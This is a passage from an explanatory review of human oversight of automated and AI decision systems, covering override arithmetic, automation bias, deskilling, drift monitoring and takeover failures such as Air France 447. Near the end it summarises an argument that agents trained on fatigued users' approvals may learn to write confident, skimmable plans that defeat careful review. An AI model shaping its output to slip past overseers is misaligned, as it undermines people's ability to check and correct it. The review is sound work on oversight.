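d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

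Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(10%) is about −1.28. An operator with a d′ of 0 is guessing. A higher c means the operator wants more evidence before intervening.

### When overrides do more harm than good

Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. A loan officer reviews them all and overrides 60% of the errors and 10% of the right answers. This fixes 30 of the 50 errors but turns 95 of the 950 right answers into new errors, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%.

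If the system's accuracy is *a*, the accuracy after review is

a + (1 − a) × H − a × F

Review therefore helps only if (1 − a) × H is greater than a × F, which means that

H / F > a / (1 − a)

With 95% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, but the officer's ratio is only 60 / 10 = 6. An officer who still caught 60% of the errors would have to override fewer than 3.2% of the right answers to improve on the system alone.

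The same officer would be useful with worse software:

| System's accuracy | H / F needed | Errors fixed per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 240 | 60 | 78.0% |
| 80% | 4 | 120 | 80 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | 90 | 87.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 30 | 95 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

The break-even point is about 86%. In practice, the officer's rates would probably change as the software improved, because people override a system less when they rarely see it fail, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

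The officer's sensitivity is about 1.5. If the bell-curve model holds, they would maximize accuracy by being more cautious and overriding only 12% of the errors and 0.4% of the right answers. They would fix about six errors and add about three, raising accuracy from 95% to 95.3%. An officer with this sensitivity should therefore almost never intervene, and the bank would be paying them to read 1,000 files for a net gain of three correct decisions. To gain much more, the bank would need an officer who is better at telling errors from right answers, perhaps because they have visited the business.

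Real experts can have similar rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI that rates teaching videos, after researchers planted errors in its output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, a ratio of 4.4. By the yes-or-no arithmetic, such reviewers would improve a system only if it were less than about 81% accurate. They noticed bigger errors more often, catching 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off.

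The condition changes if some errors matter more than others. Suppose software finds no bleeding on 1,000 head scans, but 50 of the patients do have a bleed. A doctor with the loan officer's rates would catch 30 of the bleeds and send 95 patients without a bleed for more tests. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, the doctor prevents 300 units of harm and causes 95, so the review is worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. In general, the ratio needed is a / (1 − a) multiplied by C / B, where C is the harm of overturning a right answer and B is the benefit of fixing an error. In this example, the ratio falls from 19 to 1.9.

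The arithmetic also slightly overstates operators' performance, because it treats every override of a wrong answer as correct. That is true of yes-or-no decisions, but a doctor choosing between pneumonia, heart failure and lung disease can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

### What moves the threshold

The best threshold for overriding the system depends on how often it is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of cases and all mistakes are equally bad, an officer should override only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. A letter about a broken oven might meet that standard, but a vague feeling about the applicant does not.

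People become more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people searched for targets such as weapons in X-rayed bags. When targets appeared in 2% of cases instead of 50%, people had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and they decided more quickly that nothing was there. They also looked at fewer objects in each image, so they were collecting less evidence as well as demanding more of it before reporting a target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

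Professionals have the same problem. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared how clinicians read mammograms in a laboratory test, where half the cases had cancer, and in what seemed to be their normal work, where 1% did. When cancer was rare, they missed cases that they found when it was common. None of these studies involved overriding software, but an operator who supervises a 99% accurate system is also looking for something that turns up once in a hundred cases. Reluctance to report rare events is usually sensible, and the arithmetic above supports it when all mistakes are equally serious, but it is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

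The threshold also depends on how burdensome an override is for the operator. For example, a loan officer who values fixing an error at 10 points and counts spoiling a right answer as a loss of 10 points would override whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If the bank then required a written report for each override, and the officer counted writing it as a loss of 5 points, they would override only when the system is at least 75% likely to be wrong (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5). This calculation leaves out the effect on the applicant who loses the loan.

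A heavy workload probably harms oversight in two ways. An officer with sixty files has less time to look for evidence, which reduces their sensitivity. A ten-minute phone call is also harder to fit into a busy day, which raises their threshold.

The system's advice can also change how much evidence people want. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. A "hit" meant spotting a real theme, not catching an AI error. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present (their threshold, c, fell by 0.19, or by 0.34 if the advice came with explanations). Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, so an accuracy score would not reveal that they were making a different mix of mistakes. People who could explore the evidence without receiving a recommendation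 kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. That goes too far, because their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles and none of them was doing a job they had trained for.

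### Do people and AI do better together than apart?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments resemble an operator's work with a decision-support system.

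People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When the person was better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

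Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate, but together they scored only 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. To gain 17 points over the AI on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 photographs, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is consistent with the share of errors people corrected on the birds.

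The average loss is less certain than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do in most oversight. For tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), though not significantly different from zero.

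The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI alone, which the second comparison requires. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

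Unlike the 2024 review, *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more over working alone when the AI's answers came with explanations. Bansal and colleagues showed that explanations can produce that gain just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers, so it is not evidence that people got better at catching errors. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that having people redo the system's whole job may be a poor way to use them.

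### Experiments on people with the final say

Individual experiments show how reviewers go wrong more clearly than meta-analyses, which combine studies of doctors with studies of students, and tasks involving photographs of birds with legal questions. Gaube and colleagues cite an early example, Ben Green and Yiling Chen's 2019 experiments on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, as evidence that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracy and bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them because people anchored on the number.

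In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a biased one. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, many professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

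An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that these people largely ignored the AI's advice. They ignored good and bad advice alike, which suggests that they had little sensitivity to unfairness. Reviewers who override right and wrong outputs at the same rate have a ratio of 1, so they improve a system only if it is wrong more than half the time.

Unfairness is also harder to count than inaccuracy. Langer and colleagues note that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect violations of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells software for choosing job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an employer's overseer would have to accept that standard. Without agreement on the right answer, no one can be certain that an overseer missed an error.

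In a simpler experiment, summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova had 292 students at the Swiss university ETH predict other people's scores on a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. When students had to accept the estimate as it was, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions.

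Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than ones with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. The experts checking the teaching videos did the opposite. They could presumably compare a rating with the video, whereas the students had only a short profile and probably couldn't tell which estimates were far off.

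But people who have the evidence may not use it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work labelled each of its five answers correct or incorrect. The suggestion was too harsh for some teachers' piece of work, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI.

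When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. Those who thought it came from an AI were 0.3 points, or 22%, further away. When the suggestion was too lenient, the gaps were about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, not a significant difference. The effect of the AI label is real but small. It seems more troubling that with either label, teachers who had the answer key left around half of a three-point error uncorrected.

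Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference to harsh marks mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. This explanation fits poorly with their own data, in which teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after they had given their marks, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

### Bankers who overrode without doing much damage

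Reviewers did better at a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which personal loans would default, and it was right 73% of the time on test data. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then each advised on whether to invest in ten such loans. They gave their own advice first, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and then gave final advice. They could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation.

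The bankers moved towards the AI's estimate after seeing it, but in 30% of cases their advice still differed from what the AI would have given. Their final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving the bankers the final say did not compromise quality.

If the bankers changed 30 of every 100 recommendations and ended up with 3 fewer correct ones, then about 13.5 changes were improvements and 16.5 made things worse. If the AI was also right on 73% of these particular loans, the bankers overrode half of its errors and 23% of its right answers, which made them 2.2 times as likely to override an error as a right answer. To break even, they needed a ratio of 2.7. So the bankers could tell errors from right answers to some extent, and this was nearly enough because the AI was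 far from perfect. With only 27 bankers in the study, the true effect could be a loss of several points or a small gain.

This counts against the idea that people with the final say inevitably ruin good advice. The bankers had experience, money at stake and a chance to form their own view first, though the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. They may also have been useful apart from any effect on accuracy. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had worked on it with the AI, especially for riskier loans, and they earned more as a result. A follow-up experiment traced this mainly to emotional trust, and found no sign that people expected the advice to be better. A banker's involvement would therefore presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

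### How one person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion

The same person can easily show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because automation bias means accepting a system's wrong outputs and algorithm aversion means discounting its good advice. In their review of earlier research, Yang and colleagues cite doctors, judges and supply-chain workers who discount good algorithmic advice, and recruiters who trusted a good system so much that they screened CVs badly.

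The loan officer who reviewed 1,000 decisions let 20 errors stand and overruled 95 right answers. These counts don't prove that the officer is biased for or against the software, because anyone who judges its outputs imperfectly will make both kinds of mistake. Telling the officer to trust the software more, or less, is a limited remedy. Either instruction changes how readily the officer overrules the software, which reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Both will fall only if the officer gets better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

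People can also have different thresholds for different outputs. The Greek teachers gave the AI extra deference only when it was harsh, and on average they were reluctant to let AI grade at all. Each teacher saw only one mark, so the experiment can't show the same teacher switching. But a teacher might do so, and a loan officer might accept every refusal and argue with every approval because only approved loans can go bad.

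A further cause is that people adjust too little to the system's advice. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best operator uses two thresholds. A doctor should accept weaker signs of a bleed on a scan when the software reports one than when it finds nothing, and the gap between the thresholds should grow with the software's reliability. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their thresholds in the right direction, but by too little. A doctor who makes the same small shift however reliable the software is would overrule an excellent system too often, and could follow it too often if a new scanner made it unreliable.

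## What happens when automated management goes wrong and a person must take over?

An operator who reviews recommendations can usually think a case through before anything happens. Under automated management, the software has already acted, and the situation keeps changing while the operator works out what is wrong. A takeover has six steps: the system meets conditions outside its design, the effects become visible, and the operator notices them, works out the cause, takes control and returns the process to a safe state. The operator has to finish before the damage becomes serious, so one who needs a minute each to notice, diagnose and act is too late if the fault does its damage in two minutes.

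### The loss of Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, describes the sequence of events.

The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02, leaving two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the speed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode with fewer protections. The copilots' inputs then destabilised the flight path. Neither copilot linked the missing speeds to the procedure for that fault. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had stalled: its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never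 recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a trade-press summary, adds that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and that neither copilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude. The original fault was temporary, and BEA also writes of actions "that would have made recovery possible", so a crew could have saved the aircraft.

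### What delays the operator at each step

The autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected when its speed data became inconsistent. Many learned models would keep running, because they produce an output for any input in the right format. For example, a model trained to interpret head scans will also produce results for scans from a machine that was not represented in its training data.

Bainbridge (1983) warns in *Ironies of Automation* that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. For example, a controller that keeps a tank full opens the inlet valve further as a leak grows. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. An operator who could also see the valve position would have hours of warning. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements of this kind and "fail obviously".

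Operators may miss a visible deviation too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching for only about half an hour when little happens on a display. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, expects similar lapses among clinicians whose AI rarely makes mistakes.

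Operators also look in the wrong place when they have a mistaken idea of what the automation is doing. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* defines an *automation surprise* as a case where an automated system behaves differently than its operator expects. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed while landing at San Francisco. The NTSB, the US air accident investigator, found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control and that the crew had monitored the speed inadequately. With the autothrottle in a mode called HOLD, the throttles stayed at idle as the aircraft sank below its proper path. The other pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet, according to the NTSB's slides. Rushby proposes writing down both the machine's real behaviour and the operator's picture of it as sets of states and transitions, then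 having a computer search for every sequence in which they diverge. Designers can then change the machine or the training, but only for misunderstandings they have written down.

To diagnose a fault, an operator needs *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is going on and understanding it. This takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The captain of Flight 447 entered the cockpit when the plane was already stalling, about three minutes before it crashed. Doctors can lose situation awareness too. AHRQ suggests that clinicians may remember less about their patients when software writes their notes.

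Taking control of a process is a skill. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An operator who is out of practice may also struggle to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

For the Air France crew, it was not enough that the automation "failed obviously." They knew it had disconnected, but they didn't understand the condition of the aircraft they now controlled.

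### Why automation removes the practice that operators need

This is hard to fix because, as Bainbridge argues, designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with those they couldn't work out how to automate, including the rare and confusing failures. But operators used to learn how the process behaves by doing the routine work that the machine now does. Someone who once made 40 adjustments a shift and now makes one a month has lost nearly all of that practice, and the remaining adjustment is probably an unusual one.

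Knowledge fades along with manual skill, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack it. Training helps, but it can't simulate faults that nobody has anticipated. Written procedures also have gaps, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence to fill those gaps. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

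Automation can make a process safer even when it makes operators worse at taking over. Suppose that operators running a plant by hand face 100 dangerous situations a year and mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. If automation cuts the dangerous situations to four, but the operators are so out of practice that they mishandle half, ten times the previous rate, the plant has only two accidents a year. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a case against relying on the operator as a backup, not against automation itself.

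### Do experts get worse after using AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

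Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

This comparison has no control group of doctors who never used the tool, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or a busier schedule could have lowered the detection rate. Deskilling also doesn't easily explain the results with AI in the second period. Doctors using AI found adenomas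 in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have made AI look more useful in earlier trials than it is. A change in the patients would explain the low rates with and without AI at least as well.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study found no sign that doctors missed more of the most worrying growths. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job. They say this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. In *Augmentation or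 erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) likewise treats the result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

Two later publications found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not fall, and the doctors who were already good at it seemed to improve. However, the study covered only one centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the team included developers of the AI system.

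*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
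|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which doctors might be most likely to overlook.

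Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors had got used to help more than they had lost a skill, and a hospital that permanently gives up its AI would have less to worry about. The effect would still matter for takeovers, because a system usually fails while people are still used to having it.

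### Limits, alarms and drift charts

A deployer can make takeovers rarer by limiting what the software may do alone, as on Vakhnovskyi's greenhouse platform. Unlike every other support, a limit works even if the operator is asleep. It can cap each action, the speed of change, or the total change over a day. The total matters because a fault can push a process a long way through small steps that are each allowed. Limits can't stop a wrong action within the permitted range.

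Alarms help operators notice problems sooner, but false alarms are a serious weakness. Suppose a real fault is present in one of every 1,000 hourly checks. An alarm that catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks will produce about ten false alarms for every true one, and operators will learn to silence it. Bainbridge also warns that many red lights flashing at once confuse people, and recommends software that helps them find where in the plant the fault began.

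Slow deterioration may never trigger an alarm. Sánchez describes a sepsis model in clinical use that did only moderately better than chance when outsiders tested it (an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing). Nobody using it routinely had detected that its predicted risks no longer matched what happened to patients. A single doctor sees too few cases to spot such a pattern, so someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients.

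A *control chart* is a simple way to do it. Suppose a hospital rechecks 200 of its software's readings each week and normally finds that 5% are wrong, or ten readings. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate:

p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.096

That is 9.6%, so the hospital should investigate any week with 20 or more errors. Chance alone would produce such a week less than once in five years. If a new scanner pushed the error rate to 30%, the chart would show it in the first week.

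But if the rate crept up to 7%, a typical week would have 14 errors, and the hospital could wait months for a week with 20. A *cumulative sum* chart, the type Okumura and colleagues used to follow doctors' detection rates, is better for detecting such a small rise. Each week, the hospital subtracts an allowance, say 12, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it goes negative. Weeks with 14, 13, 15, 14 and 16 errors give running totals of 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12. If the hospital investigates when the total reaches 10, it acts in the fifth week, even though no week had 20 errors.

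Both charts require correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. A lender may wait a year to learn which borrowers default. In the meantime, it can chart the inputs, such as the share of applicants with a recent late payment. This shows whether conditions have changed, but not whether the model has got worse. The lender could also chart how often officers override the model, but relying on that chart alone is risky because the override rate could also stay stable if officers had stopped paying attention.

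### Why a stop button may not help

Stopping an automated system is safe only if the process it controls stays safe when nothing controls it. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that operators can simply shut down from those they have to stabilise, such as an aircraft in the air. The emergency on Flight 447 began when the autopilot disconnected, which had the same effect as someone switching it off.

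The alternative is a *safe default state*, a simple way of running that the system falls back on until a person is ready. These are invented examples, apart from the aircraft:

| System | What happens if someone just stops it | Possible default |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot with no reliable speed data | The pilots must fly by hand at once | Pilots hold known pitch and thrust settings |
| Benefit payments | Claimants get no money | Repeat last month's payment |
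| Greenhouse heating in a frost | The crop freezes | A basic thermostat |
| Loan decisions | Applicants wait | Officers decide the urgent cases |

A default has to be independent of whatever broke. The basic thermostat is useless if it reads the same faulty sensor as the main controller. Most defaults are also safe only for a while. Repeating last month's benefit payment is sensible for a few weeks, but after six months it will be wrong for anyone whose circumstances have changed. The deployer therefore needs to set a deadline for a person to take over.

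How much the person should do depends on the time available. According to Bainbridge, if the process can wait several minutes, an operator can think and then shut it down by hand. When there is less time, operators can gain some by using well-practised responses. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response must be automated. If engineers can't build a reliable automated response and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process.

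Reversible actions give the operator more time. A lender that holds refusals for a day can withdraw a faulty batch before it harms anyone. Once the refusals go out, some applicants will borrow elsewhere at a worse rate. Delaying an action is often the easiest way to make it reversible, provided the delay itself does no harm.

Operators also have to practise. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is unrealistic. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors also have scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. If the AI helps, practising without it on real patients could harm some of them. In the Polish study's second period, adenoma detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without. If that difference is real, switching the AI off for one patient in ten would mean missing adenomas in about three more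 patients per 1,000 overall. A hospital might accept that to keep its doctors competent, but the patients examined without AI could reasonably prefer that doctors practise on a simulator.

### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or making payments. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to these agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

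They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and asks for permission so often that users begin to approve requests without looking. Because the agent does the work, users also lose practice and no longer know the state of the task. Developers may then train later agents on users' approvals, which had no equivalent in Bainbridge's factories. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed plans, which make careful oversight even harder.

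Mitchell and colleagues want developers to limit what agents can do alone and to require explicit checks before consequential actions. They want deployers to schedule breaks and unaided work, and to plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Bainbridge warned that a related practice, artificially raising a computer's failure rate, would make operators stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user must keep track of a plan already under way.

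Experiments support part of this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could get answers from an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and persisted less. But the others had just practiced by solving 15 problems themselves, so the AI group may have missed a chance to learn rather than lost any ability they already had.

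Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found something similar with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and those who put in more independent effort improved more. Performance with AI was also an overly optimistic predictor of performance alone, which should concern any deployer that judges its operators' readiness by their assisted results.

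*Borrowed or kept?* reports the most useful experiment for designers, because it varied how people used the AI. Twenty minutes after a writing session, people told to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse without it than people who had never had it, but people who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not.

These findings fit Bainbridge's account of lost practice, but they don't establish that overseeing an agent damages an overseer. The participants did short tasks with an assistant, and none was an experienced professional supervising an agent for months. The colonoscopy studies did follow professionals, but their results conflict on whether unaided performance falls at all. The training loop is plausible too, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and cite no measurement of it in a deployed agent. *Borrowed or kept?* suggests that the damage depends on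 whether people still do some of the thinking. Requiring an overseer to sketch a plan before reading the agent's might therefore prevent much of the damage, though it would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

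## Do clinicians catch the errors of diagnostic AI?

Requiring doctors to make their own judgment before seeing an AI's did not help them resist a failing system in a study by Schlicker and colleagues, though it may preserve their skills. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians working under supervision, and 11 experienced physicians) classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half classified each sound themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

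The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, another clue that something was wrong.

With the AI, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Without it, accuracy did not change significantly, although the researchers could measure this only in the 24 people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the first block, participants using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, and in the other three they were less accurate than people working without it. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants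 rejected 58% of the wrong advice, compared with the roughly 50% they would have rejected by guessing at random.

Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes. Answering before seeing the AI's output did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's output first.

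Participants lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves. Participants were wrong to keep believing the figure, but their self-doubt would be reasonable if it were true. By the earlier arithmetic, a doctor should override a 96% accurate system only on evidence at least 24 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right (0.96 / 0.04).

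Participants had some evidence that the AI was unreliable, because they would disagree with it more often when it was less accurate. A doctor who is right 75% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of every ten sounds when it is 90% accurate, five when it is 50% accurate, and seven or eight when it is always wrong. A doctor who counted the disagreements could notice this, but few people keep count while listening to heart sounds. A hospital's software could count for them, and Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures.

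The researchers acknowledge several limits to the experiment. More than a third of the participants were students, although experience did not affect the results. Participants worked in a quiet laboratory on one part of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine and no vital signs. The AI's accuracy fell quickly and never rose, so the order of the blocks may have influenced the results. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and tired doctors under time pressure could do worse.

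### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Doctors often find out later whether a patient recovered, which could expose a faulty system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this possibility in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and saw after each decision whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

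In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
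| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made the error harder to discover. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those treated recovered. That left only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. The more often a doctor follows a recommendation to treat, the less the doctor learns about how patients do without treatment. Doctors can't ethically withhold a promising drug from real patients just to check the software, so a hospital needs a proper trial to do that.

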